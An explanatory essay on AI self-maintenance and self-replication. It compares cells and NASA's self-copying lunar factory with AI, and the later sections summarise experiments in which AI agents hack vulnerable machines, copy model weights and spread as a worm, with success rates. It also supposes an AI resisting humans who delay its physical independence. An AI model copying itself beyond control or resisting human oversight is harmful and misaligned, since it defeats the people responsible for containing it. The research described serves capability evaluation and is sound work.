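# Self-maintenance and self-replication in AI, and why superintelligence may come first

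## What it takes for an AI to keep itself going

Self-maintenance is the ability of an organism or a machine to find its own energy and materials and to repair or replace its own parts. Self-replication is the ability to make a working copy of itself. Nearly every living thing can do both. A bacterium takes in food, rebuilds its worn molecules and splits into two bacteria that can do the same. A laptop can do neither. It gets its power from a wall socket, a technician repairs it, and a long chain of factories makes the next one.

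The best artificial intelligence (AI) systems now reason at or beyond expert level in many fields, but, like a laptop, they cannot power, repair or rebuild their own hardware. Some writers expect the gap between AI's reasoning and its ability to maintain itself to grow before it closes. They think superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could arrive while people still have to supply its electricity and maintain its chips.

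The mismatch is already visible in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), a study of whether a language model can reproduce and evolve as organisms do. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the study's code and ran every experiment, while Hintze prompted it, reviewed the code and checked the results. Computing clusters at Dalarna University in Sweden and at Michigan State University supplied part of the computing power. The model did much of a research assistant's job, but the universities still had to keep the clusters running.

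### What a running model consists of

A language model is a file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of them. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, but the file does nothing until a program loads it onto chips, which do the arithmetic behind each word of output. For a large model, the chips sit in racks in a data centre, along with network equipment and cooling. The data centre draws electricity from a grid or its own generators, and staff replace the parts that fail. Making those parts takes a whole industry, including chip factories with their own machines and specialists.

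A model alone only produces output. It can act on parts of this stack when developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that it can carry out a task in many steps by itself. Hintze points out that a model normally cannot read its own weights, but an agent with a command line and access to the file system could copy the file that holds them and start a second instance. An agent can also write and fix the software that loads the weights.

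Copying a model's weight file takes little computing and loses nothing, but a model cannot easily recreate itself without that file. Hintze tried to recreate a small model with 0.6 billion weights by training a blank network of the same design to imitate its output. After about two days on a data-centre chip, the new network had recovered roughly a third of the original's lead over random guessing on a set of benchmarks.

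An AI agent can act on its hardware only indirectly. It can report that a chip has failed, but it cannot pull the chip out of the rack. It can send messages and, if it has money, pay someone to do the work. Paying is worth taking seriously as a route, since most companies also pay someone else to keep their servers running.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six AI agents could keep themselves going over about twelve weeks. The agents had long-term memory, internet access and a starting balance of $600, and exhausting the budget counted as death. The researchers also deleted a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation. No agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, and from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. The first outside income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one of the agents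 had compiled.

Part of the trouble was that websites ask for phone numbers and set puzzles to keep programs out, so people had to create accounts for the agents. People also had to repair failures during the run. But Masumori and colleagues saw a weakness in the agents too: a model that competently solves problems it is given does markedly worse when it has to find and solve the problems that affect its own survival. Early in the run, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up every few minutes and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval.

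Newer models have since overtaken the ones in this experiment, and $5 is surely not the most an agent can earn from a sale. But even an agent that could pay all its own bills would be some way short of maintaining itself, because, like any customer, it would depend on people to accept its payment and do the work.

### Four abilities that come apart

Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems, have long treated survival as several abilities rather than one. *Artificial life* (2021), a survey of that field, lists robustness, self-repair and self-replication separately among the properties that living systems have and traditional technologies lack. For AI, four abilities need separate names, and each can exist without the others.

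Robustness is the ability to keep working through damage, wear and unfamiliar conditions without outside help. A disk array is slightly robust because it stores data with some redundancy across several hard disks, so it keeps working when one fails. But it cannot replace failed disks, and after enough failures the data are lost. It also handles only a kind of failure that its designers foresaw, and handling unforeseen problems is the harder part of robustness.

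A self-maintaining system must also find its own energy and materials, and repair or replace its own parts. A mule does this well. It grazes, its cuts heal, and it can live for decades, but it almost never reproduces. A donkey has 62 chromosomes and a horse has 64, so a mule has 63. *Chromosome study of a fertile donkey x mare hybrid* (Barasc, Calgaro and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this mismatch disrupts the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The paper describes one of the few known exceptions, a mule in Morocco that gave birth to a viable male. Without horses and donkeys to produce more mules, even a healthy herd dies out within one lifetime. The same would be true of robots that could repair themselves but could not build other robots.

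Software copying means that an AI places a working copy of a model on an existing computer. A computer virus does the equivalent with a much simpler program. Although a virus can spread to a million disks, it cannot repair any of them. It also does not copy the machinery it needs to run. Hintze notes that self-replicating programs rely on an interpreter, the software that carries out their instructions.

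Physical replication means making new hardware and bodies from raw materials, as a cell makes a second cell. Cases without self-maintenance are hard to find, because organisms that reproduce generally also feed themselves. The closest is a laboratory experiment by Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), described in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*. They grew stem cells from frog embryos into small swimming balls of about 3,000 cells, then put twelve of these balls in a dish with some 60,000 loose frog cells. The swimming balls pushed loose cells into piles, and over five days the larger piles developed into new swimming balls. No new balls formed when the dish had no swimmers in it.

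The process stopped after one generation in four of five trials and after two in the fifth, because each generation of offspring was smaller than the one before. A C-shaped parent, which the team found with an evolutionary algorithm, raised the maximum to four generations. The balls could not feed, so they fell apart after 10 to 14 days, when they had used up the energy stored in the original egg. Calling this physical replication is generous, because the "raw materials" were living cells and the experimenters supplied a fresh dish of them for every round. Although the balls cannot feed, they can heal, which is half of self-maintenance. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, a review article, describes tests in which similar clusters of frog cells closed a cut halfway through their bodies within 15 minutes.

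Hintze argues that a system can need outside machinery and still count as alive. No known organism builds itself from nothing. Humans must get some amino acids from food, and biological viruses use a host's entire copying apparatus. That seems right, and it makes self-maintenance and replication matters of degree. For self-copying systems, engineers express the degree as closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. But a data centre's dependence on its technicians differs from a plant's dependence on sunlight in a way that matters for AI, because technicians can die or refuse to work, while the sun keeps shining whatever the plant does.

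### Yamakawa's version of the claim

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, makes the claim about timing explicitly in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024). He thinks it reasonable to expect AI to surpass human intelligence within a decade, but he considers sustaining oneself in the physical world a fundamentally different capacity, which AI systems do not have.

His reason starts from a difference between digital and organic life. An organism's mind belongs to one particular body, while an AI's software can be copied and stored almost independently of any particular machine. *Mortal Computation* (2023) calls ordinary software "immortal" because it still runs after someone moves it to different hardware. In a "mortal" system, the computation can't be separated from the material that carries it out. This kind of immortality protects an AI against the loss of any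 one computer, but not against the loss of all of them, because every copy needs a chip to run on, chips eventually fail, and copying a file does not produce a chip.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) notes that living things could repair themselves, take in material and replicate long before any form of intelligence emerged. Any animal that can reason had ancestors that could already feed themselves and heal, but AI has no such ancestors, because people have supplied its energy and repairs from the start.

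*Mortal Computation* ties intelligent behaviour to a system's persistence in an environment that could destroy it, and suggests that general intelligence in machines may require mortal hardware. If a strong form of this claim were true, superintelligence could not come before self-maintenance. But ordinary copyable models already do expert work without looking after any hardware, which counts heavily against the strong form. A weaker form seems more plausible, given that the OpenLife agents were much better at set tasks than at keeping themselves going.

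[Correction: the last sentence above contains a garbled phrase. It should read: "A weaker form looks more plausible: the OpenLife agents were much better at set tasks than at keeping themselves going."]

The robots built by Wyder and colleagues show how early the hardware work is. Their modules are bars 28 centimetres long that lengthen, shorten and connect with magnets. Six of them can crawl together and fold into a tetrahedron, which can then pick up a seventh bar and use it as a walking stick. In another test, a robot dropped a dead bar and replaced it with one it found nearby. But a person controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment, and the spare parts came ready-made with charged batteries. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, Hod Lipson, who leads the laboratory, gives a practical reason to continue the work: "We can't rely on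 humans to maintain these machines."

Swapping a bar is a small part of what an AI would need to do to keep itself going. Yamakawa lists 21 technologies, drawn from his own knowledge and conversation with ChatGPT. Seven concern hardware, from self-diagnosis and spare parts to chip factories and full self-replication. Three concern energy and materials. The rest cover sensing, learning, communication and ethical judgment, some of which AI systems already do well.

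He then asked chatbots to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve with different amounts of human help, on a scale from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). In four of five runs, the difficulty ratings rose as human help decreased. For AI systems working alone on Earth, many of the technologies were rated a century or more away in two of those four runs. In the other two, most were rated several decades to a century away, except for self-replication and ethics. Yamakawa concludes that full independence without human support would probably take over a hundred years at the current level of technology, and that human help could shorten this considerably.

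These figures deserve very little weight. The fifth run reversed the usual order, with AI alone in space having the easiest time. Gemini produced that result, though it had given the usual order in the previous run. One of the other runs used a version of ChatGPT whose knowledge ended in September 2021. Yamakawa himself warns against trusting the predictions much.

A better argument for his ordering does not depend on chatbots. Research on learning methods happens inside computers, so it speeds up as computers improve, and an AI that does this research can use each new method to look for the next. Physical experiments do not speed up in the same way. For example, a faster chip does not make a metal part wear out sooner in a durability test. This is a reason to expect intelligence to pull ahead, but how far is unclear, because a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than human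 engineers do.

People have bargaining power for as long as AI needs their physical labor, Yamakawa observes, and they might deliberately delay AI's physical independence to keep that power. An AI system that aims to stay in existence might then resist them.

This leaves open which of the four abilities AI systems still lack, how far off those abilities are, and whether the order in which they arrive changes the danger. A superintelligence that still needed power-plant workers would have a reason to keep them alive, at least until there was self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. It is much less clear whether it would also have a reason to leave them in charge.

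## A living cell and a self-copying lunar factory

Bacteria are the simplest things known to maintain and copy themselves. Nobody has built a machine that can do the same from raw materials, but NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) contains a design for a factory that would land on the Moon and build more factories. Comparing this design with a cell shows what a machine would need to be independent and what makes that hard to achieve.

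### What a bacterium makes and what it must be fed

*Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports 4,637 protein-coding genes in *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. In a rich broth, one *E. coli* cell can become two in about 20 minutes. Given only glucose and a few mineral salts, it grows more slowly but makes everything else it needs, including all twenty amino acids in its proteins.

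A cell in an easier environment can do without most of that equipment. To find out how much, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a goat parasite with a small genome. They disrupted its genes at random to see which it could lose, then built shortened genomes and transplanted them into cells of a related species. The version they published in 2016 had 473 genes and tended to grow into long filaments. After the team put back 19 of the deleted genes, the cells became regular spheres about 400 nanometres across. This version, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes and doubles about every two hours. Its genome is smaller than that of any natural cell that can replicate on its own.

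The team got there largely by deleting genes, without fully understanding the ones that remained. In 2019, Breuer and colleagues still did not know what 30 of the essential genes did.

Nearly half of the minimal cell's protein-coding genes deal with storing, copying and reading genetic information. The cell copies its own DNA, gets energy from glucose, and builds its own ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* simulates a 105-minute cell cycle in which the cell copies its DNA from minute 5 to minute 50. Two sets of copying machinery travel in opposite directions around the circular chromosome, each at 100 letters a second, so copying all 543,000 letters takes about 45 minutes.

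The cell cannot make most of its building blocks. It imports amino acids, the components of DNA and RNA, fatty acids, several vitamins and various salts. In the laboratory these come from a rich broth called SP4, and in 2019 nobody had worked out a fully specified recipe that supported the cell's normal growth.

The gene count depends on that rich broth, because the team tested which genes a cell could lose while growing in it. The genome is therefore minimal only for a cell whose surroundings supply the rest of what it needs. If the broth lacked one necessary amino acid, 493 genes would be too few. Any system's ability to copy itself is likewise less impressive the more its environment supplies.

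*The Triadic Principle of Biology* proposes that a cell is not autonomous if, over more than several generations, it depends on a highly specific input that it cannot make. Glucose is a fairly undemanding requirement because many natural processes produce it, while a finished ribosome is a very demanding one. The vitamins and amino acids that the minimal cell needs fall in between.

### Repair without stopping

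A cell repairs itself mostly by replacing parts, with the same machinery it uses to grow. When a protein loses its shape, helper proteins may refold it. If that fails, enzymes cut it up, and ribosomes can use the pieces in new proteins. Breuer and colleagues assign 25 of the minimal cell's genes to folding, sorting and breaking down proteins, and another 38 to maintaining DNA.

A cell has to repair its DNA, because DNA holds the instructions for everything else. DNA has two matching strands, so when one is damaged, enzymes can cut out the damaged section and rebuild it using the other strand as a template.

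A cell does all of this without shutting down. An average minimal cell contains about 77,000 protein molecules and up to about 670 ribosomes, so it can lose one and keep working while it makes another. This ability takes a lot of the cell's resources. In Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive*, the biophysicist Jamie Williamson says that about a third of a bacterium's ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes.

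Repair is therefore partly a by-product of replication. A system that can make all its own parts can also make spares. But to repair itself, it must also detect and remove the failed part, and a system can copy itself without being able to do either.

The best recent example is the SpudCell, which Kate Adamala and colleagues at the University of Minnesota announced in July 2026. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) describes how they put purified DNA, enzymes and other molecules inside a fatty membrane, and the result grew, copied its DNA and divided. Its genome has about 90,000 letters (Eisberg, *SpudCell*, 2026), about a sixth as many as the minimal cell's. The cell has no genes for metabolism. The researchers feed it small bubbles of sugar, fats, enzymes and finished ribosomes, which fuse with it. It also has no system for clearing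 away damaged proteins, though Adamala wants to add one.

Youmshajekian (2026) reports in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* that SpudCells break down after about five generations. The missing ribosome factory may be one reason, and inheritance is another problem. The genome consists of seven separate circles of DNA, and a cell needs at least one copy of each. After five generations, only about 30% of the cells had a full set. If each circle has the same independent chance of reaching a daughter cell, that chance must be nearly 97% per division, so a 3% risk of losing each circle is enough to leave most cells without a full set after five divisions. Natural cells have hundreds of necessary parts and survive because they have many layers of error correction.

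Some of the SpudCell's other gaps look easier to close. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and membrane biosynthesis* describes artificial vesicles that copy their DNA and make their own membrane material, using a genome for only six proteins. The ribosome is much harder to make. It has more than 50 proteins as well as RNA, and according to Science News nobody has yet made a working one from scratch.

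### Von Neumann's constructor

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could copy itself, which seemed to pose a logical problem. To build a copy, the machine needs a description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution was to use the description twice, in two different ways. His machine has a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes. It also has a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it. Call the constructor A, the copier B, and the description of the two together d(A + B). The complete machine is

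A + B + d(A + B).

The constructor follows the description d(A + B) and builds a new A + B. The copier then duplicates d(A + B) and puts the duplicate into the new machine, completing it. The description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which avoids an infinite regress. Cells work the same way. They read their DNA to make proteins, and they copy it letter by letter regardless of what it encodes. Von Neumann devised this scheme before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

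Von Neumann proved that the scheme works on an imaginary grid of squares, each in one of 29 states that change according to the states of its neighbours. A suitable pattern of squares acts as a machine that can build a copy of itself elsewhere on the grid. But NASA's study group noticed that a machine on this grid cannot inspect an unfamiliar square to find out its state, so even a machine that can copy itself has little ability to repair itself or another machine.

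Von Neumann also sketched a physical version, a robot in a sea of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one its instructions call for, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together until it has a second robot. It then copies its instruction tape into the new robot and switches it on. The robot doesn't have to make any of the parts, because they are already finished. Von Neumann knew that a designer can make self-replication trivial by choosing complicated enough parts. The NASA group gave the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

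Today's AI models have most of the informational parts this scheme requires, but they lack the constructor, a set of machines that can turn ore and sunlight into more machines.

### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA group met at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980 and tried to design such a constructor for the Moon. A "seed" of 100 tonnes would land there and spend a year unpacking itself into a disc 120 metres wide. Paving robots would melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig up more soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would separate out the useful elements. Furnaces and lasers would turn these into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts, repair the factory and expand it. A roof of solar cells would supply the power. Once set up, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one complete copy.

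The group chose both main figures, 100 tonnes and one year, as trial values. A mass of 100 tonnes was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, and it lay between earlier estimates for simpler and more ambitious systems. The group's estimates for the subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. That is consistent with the trial value, but Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the same design in a shorter paper, call the component figures only crude estimates. The factory's computers needed 272 gigabits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which is less than most new phones hold today.

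A self-copying lunar factory is attractive because its growth compounds. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports an estimate that an ordinary 100-tonne lunar plant would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells. If each factory instead builds one copy of itself a year, then by the group's figures there are 512 factories in the tenth working year, which could together make 51,200 tonnes a year. If the factories cooperate on each new copy, growth is faster, and output passes a million tonnes a year in that same year.

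### The cost of incomplete closure

This growth assumes complete closure, and the group distinguished three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can make all its own parts, energy closure if it can power the work, and information closure if it can control the work without outside help. Matter closure also requires the factory to make enough of each part, fast enough.

The study cites a figure of 90 to 96% for matter closure, but this comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to replicate. It does not describe the lunar seed. The remaining 4 to 10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light to ship and hard to make.

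A simple formula gives the price of the gap. Suppose a factory has mass M and closure c, the share of its own mass that it can make. Each copy then needs (1 − c)M of imported parts. If the supplier sends a mass I of these parts every year, the whole population of factories can make at most

I / ((1 − c)M)

copies a year, however many factories there are. For M = 100 tonnes and c = 0.96, each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports.

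| Closure | Imports per 100-tonne copy | Most copies a year from 100 tonnes of imports |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 25 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 1,000 |

At 96% closure, each imported tonne is enough for 25 tonnes of factory. But any closure below 100% eventually turns exponential growth into linear growth, unless imports grow too. Suppose 100 tonnes of vitamin parts arrive each year, none are stockpiled, and each 100-tonne factory can build one copy a year. The population doubles annually from 1 factory to 32 in five years. After that, the imports allow only 25 new factories a year, so there are 157 after ten years, compared with 1,024 if doubling had continued.

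Repairs also use imports. If a tenth of every factory wears out each year, vitamin parts included, then each factory needs 0.4 tonnes of imports a year for repairs. A supply of 100 tonnes a year can maintain at most 250 factories, with nothing left for building new ones. If the shipments stop, the factories begin to fail once the stored imports run out.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

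Part of the difficulty is chemical. For each element, the NASA group calculated how much lunar soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of new factory. If O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I its share of the soil (not the imports above), and E the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, the answer is O/(E × I) kilograms. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, and the group assumed 93% recovery. If copper made up 0.1% of the factory, every kilogram of factory would require about 75 kilograms of soil. Aluminium makes up nearly 7% of the soil, which is a good reason to use aluminium wire, as the design does.

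The group ran this calculation for three different mixtures of elements. All three passed 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure took 45 kilograms for the lunar design, which uses 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mixture of 84 elements based on American industry. Most of that soil is processed to obtain small amounts of scarce elements.

These figures cover only raw materials. A factory could have every element it needs and still be unable to make a bearing. The balls in a bearing must be rounder than a casting robot can make them, so the factory needs grinding machines, which themselves need precise bearings. Each machine added to make a missing part can require new kinds of parts. According to Freitas and Zachary, the list of parts stops growing only if making each kind adds, on average, fewer than one new kind. If that average is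 r, a starting list of 1,000 kinds grows to 1,000/(1 − r), which is 10,000 kinds when r is 0.9 and 100,000 when r is 0.99.

Some equipment also works poorly below a certain size. The smallest practical version of the factory's acid plant weighed about a tonne. The mass estimates allow only three tonnes for making electronics, which looks far too little for anything like today's AI chips, since those depend on an international industry.

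Cells largely avoid this problem. One type of machine, the ribosome, makes every kind of protein in the cell, including its own, from the same twenty amino acids. Making a new kind of protein takes a new gene, but usually not a new kind of machine. Factories have no machine this general. The ribosome's generality is the main attraction of engineered organisms as a possible shortcut to self-sufficient AI.

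Measuring closure by mass also makes the gap look smaller than it is. A factory that can make 99.9% of itself by mass but has no source of control chips cannot produce a single working copy. The formula does account for this, since it gives zero copies when nothing is imported.

### AI's imported parts

For AI, the imports are human labour and the products of human industry. The world economy, including its people, has nearly full closure because it makes all the machines it uses. NASA's report says that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate." The important question for AI is how much of this ability would remain without the people.

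The same formula works with hours of labour in place of tonnes. Suppose that building one more data centre takes L hours of work, including everything behind it from the mines to the power plant. If machines can do a share c of that work and people supply H hours a year, the economy can add at most H/((1 − c)L) data centres a year. At a closure of 96% (c = 0.96), the same human workforce can support 25 times as much construction as it could without automation. An AI-run economy could therefore become very large while people did only a small part of the work, but it would still halt if they all stopped.

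Factories scored high on a narrow version of this measure long ago. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where robots would build robots, and expected it to need less than a tenth of the usual workforce within five years. That figure counts only labour inside the plant, not the workers at the other companies that supplied the steel, motors and electronics.

The strongest reason to think AI could close the gap quickly is that closure depends on the design. The lunar factory needs far less soil than a copy of American industry would, because its designers left out most of the difficult elements. A superintelligence could redesign industry around fewer materials and simpler parts, and accept worse machines as a result. It could also build up in stages. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) models a lunar industry that starts with equipment that is controlled from Earth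 and cannot fully replicate itself. The industry reaches full closure and autonomy after about 20 years, with a total of as little as 12 tonnes landed on the Moon.

Nobody has built either system, so it is hard to judge how much this would help. Freitas and Zachary say the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown. A clever design might need a few hundred tonnes of equipment or something like the industry of a whole country.

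The last gap could also stay open for economic reasons. *Are self replicating machines feasible* argues that a self-replicating machine needs nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information, but Freitas and Zachary point out that stopping at 90 to 95% and importing the rest may well be cheaper. The lunar factory's owners could do that because Earth could supply the parts. Companies that automate their industries are in the same position as long as they can hire people. They will probably automate whatever is cheap to automate and pay people to do the rest. AI would then still depend on human work well after machines do most of it, unless a person or an AI system sets out to remove that dependence.

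## Language models that copy themselves onto other computers

Software that copies itself uses computers that someone else has already built, so it needs no mines, furnaces or bearings. This is much easier than anything the NASA group attempted, and it is the one kind of self-replication that AI has largely acquired. In tests during 2026, open-weight models copied their own weights to new machines, started them there, and set the new copies to work on the next machine.

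### Testing the parts, then the whole

Researchers began testing whether language models could copy themselves onto other computers before any model could do so. They worried that a model could get hold of computers, run itself on them and keep spreading with nobody in control. In 2023, evaluators built four simple agents from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, and gave them a dozen tasks that such a model would need to be able to do. The agents completed only the easiest of these tasks.

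RepliBench, a 2025 test suite by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into parts and tests them with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining money and computers, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, installing the model elsewhere, and staying there for a long time. The team tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly.

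RepliBench scores each part of self-replication separately, but a working copy needs every step to succeed in the same run, so the results don't easily show how likely a model is to copy itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but it had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

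A team at Fudan University in Shanghai did test the whole sequence, and reported in March 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could make a separate, working copy of themselves. Some used models with 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work gave the agent direct access to the place where the copy would run. A model loose on the internet would first have to get that access.

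### Palisade's experiments

Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, made gaining access to the second computer part of the test. In each run, an agent on one computer had to take control of another that was deliberately vulnerable. It then had to copy over a model's weights and its harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The researchers gave the agent instructions at the start and no help after that.

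| Agent | Model it copied | Successes | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
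| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, even with only 36 runs per model, because the 95% confidence intervals are about 2 to 18% for the older model and 65 to 90% for the newer one.

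Air and colleagues leave out runs in which the model refused the instruction. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but it makes a large difference for some models, such as GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. Refusals offer little protection with an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, or ask again.

The second column of the table matters more, because the Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves. They could not access their own weights, which are kept on their companies' servers, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight Chinese model, to install. Each success by Claude Opus 4.6 therefore produced a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B, which would have had to do any further copying itself, at its much lower success rate. The 81% is evidence of how well a strong model can install a weaker one.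 The highest success rate in the table for a model copying itself is 33%, achieved by Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights and ran on a single data-centre chip.

The strongest models are the hardest to move because they are so large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, gives an estimate of more than 5 trillion weights for some of them. At one byte per weight, that is 5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of more than 60 of the 80-gigabyte chips in Palisade's tests. Few places could hold a copy that large, and whoever runs the computers there would probably notice it. But small models are quickly catching up to what large ones could do months earlier. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's success rate, while GPT-5 had never succeeded.

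Taking control of the target computer was often easier than moving the weights. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 64% of runs, then handed over to a second agent to move the weights. The second agent found the right files in only 26% of runs. Qwen3.6-35B took control in 81% of runs and finished the job in 13%. Many runs therefore failed because the agents lost track of a long task, the kind of weakness that has been shrinking fastest in AI agents.

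### Copies that make copies

A growing population requires more than one successful copy, so Air and colleagues tested further generations. They saved the state of a target machine after a successful run and used it as the starting point for an attack on another machine. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of first-generation runs, 9% of second-generation runs and 6% of third-generation runs. The weights were the same each time and the targets differed, so the fall doesn't show that the copies were getting worse.

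A copy that gets only one attempt would nearly always be the last of its line at these rates. The chance of three successes in a row is 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand. But a program can try again. For a population to grow, each copy must make more than one working copy, on average, before someone removes it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a copy makes n attempts, growth requires

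n × p > 1.

At a 19% success rate, a copy needs at least six attempts to average one new copy, and at 6% it needs at least 17. Whether it gets that many depends on how many vulnerable machines it can find and how long it goes unnoticed, neither of which the experiment measured.

The most impressive run used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with a single instruction. The model took control of the American machine, copied itself there and passed on its instructions. The new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the run, with the last copy in working order.

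If every copy could keep up that pace and always had a new target, the population would double almost 27 times in a day and pass 100 million. There aren't that many suitable chips, so the supply of targets would limit the spread long before the speed of copying did. The researchers had also made the targets easy to find and break into. Each machine had the address of the next target, which had one easy weakness, no other defences and a chip large enough to hold the model. Real computers with such chips are expensive, and their owners tend to monitor them.

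Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile attached fewer consequences to autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for stricter safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

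### A worm on a network of 33 machines

A computer worm spreads by itself, copying its code from one machine to another. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks use. WannaCry, one such worm, reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, mostly from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They tested a worm that uses a language model to make a plan for each machine it reaches.

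The researchers released the worm in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices, all of which they had given common security weaknesses. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and placed a working copy on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. If each copy of a copy counts as a new generation, the longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven.

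The worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, which is equivalent to doubling every 1.6 days. This is far slower than Palisade's chain, but growth in a closed network must slow as targets run out, so the worm presumably spread faster in the first days than in the last.

Most small devices cannot run a language model. When the worm captures a machine with a graphics chip, it installs the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to that model. So 20 infected machines may be running fewer than 20 models. If defenders removed the few machines with graphics chips, the remaining copies would have no model to query until they captured another such machine. Guan and colleagues stress that the worm needs no account with an AI company. No company can therefore cut it off, and because the victims pay for the computing, each new infection costs the attacker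 nothing.

The model in this worm fits on a single graphics chip, and researchers had dismissed models of that size in earlier studies as too weak for the job. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the harness, which divides the work into phases, stores the agent's findings and supplies technical information that the model lacks. Each copy includes the harness, so the worm doesn't have to recreate it. But people designed it, so the result partly reflects the researchers' skill at building agents. A criminal group could supply the same skill, but a small model that escaped by itself, without a good harness, would probably do worse.

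### Anthropic's television boxes

The experiments so far needed at least some data-centre chips or good graphics cards. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could run on cheap household devices instead. They published their results for Anthropic on 12 October.

Their simplest result concerns speed. They bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes, at about $55 each, and split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. The model has 26 billion weights and each box has 4 gigabytes of memory, so no single box could hold it. Together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take

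1,000 / 0.39 ≈ 2,560 seconds,

which is about 43 minutes. A person could write the same text by hand in less time. An agent that has to read error messages, think and try again can easily use 100,000 tokens on one job, and at this speed that takes three days.

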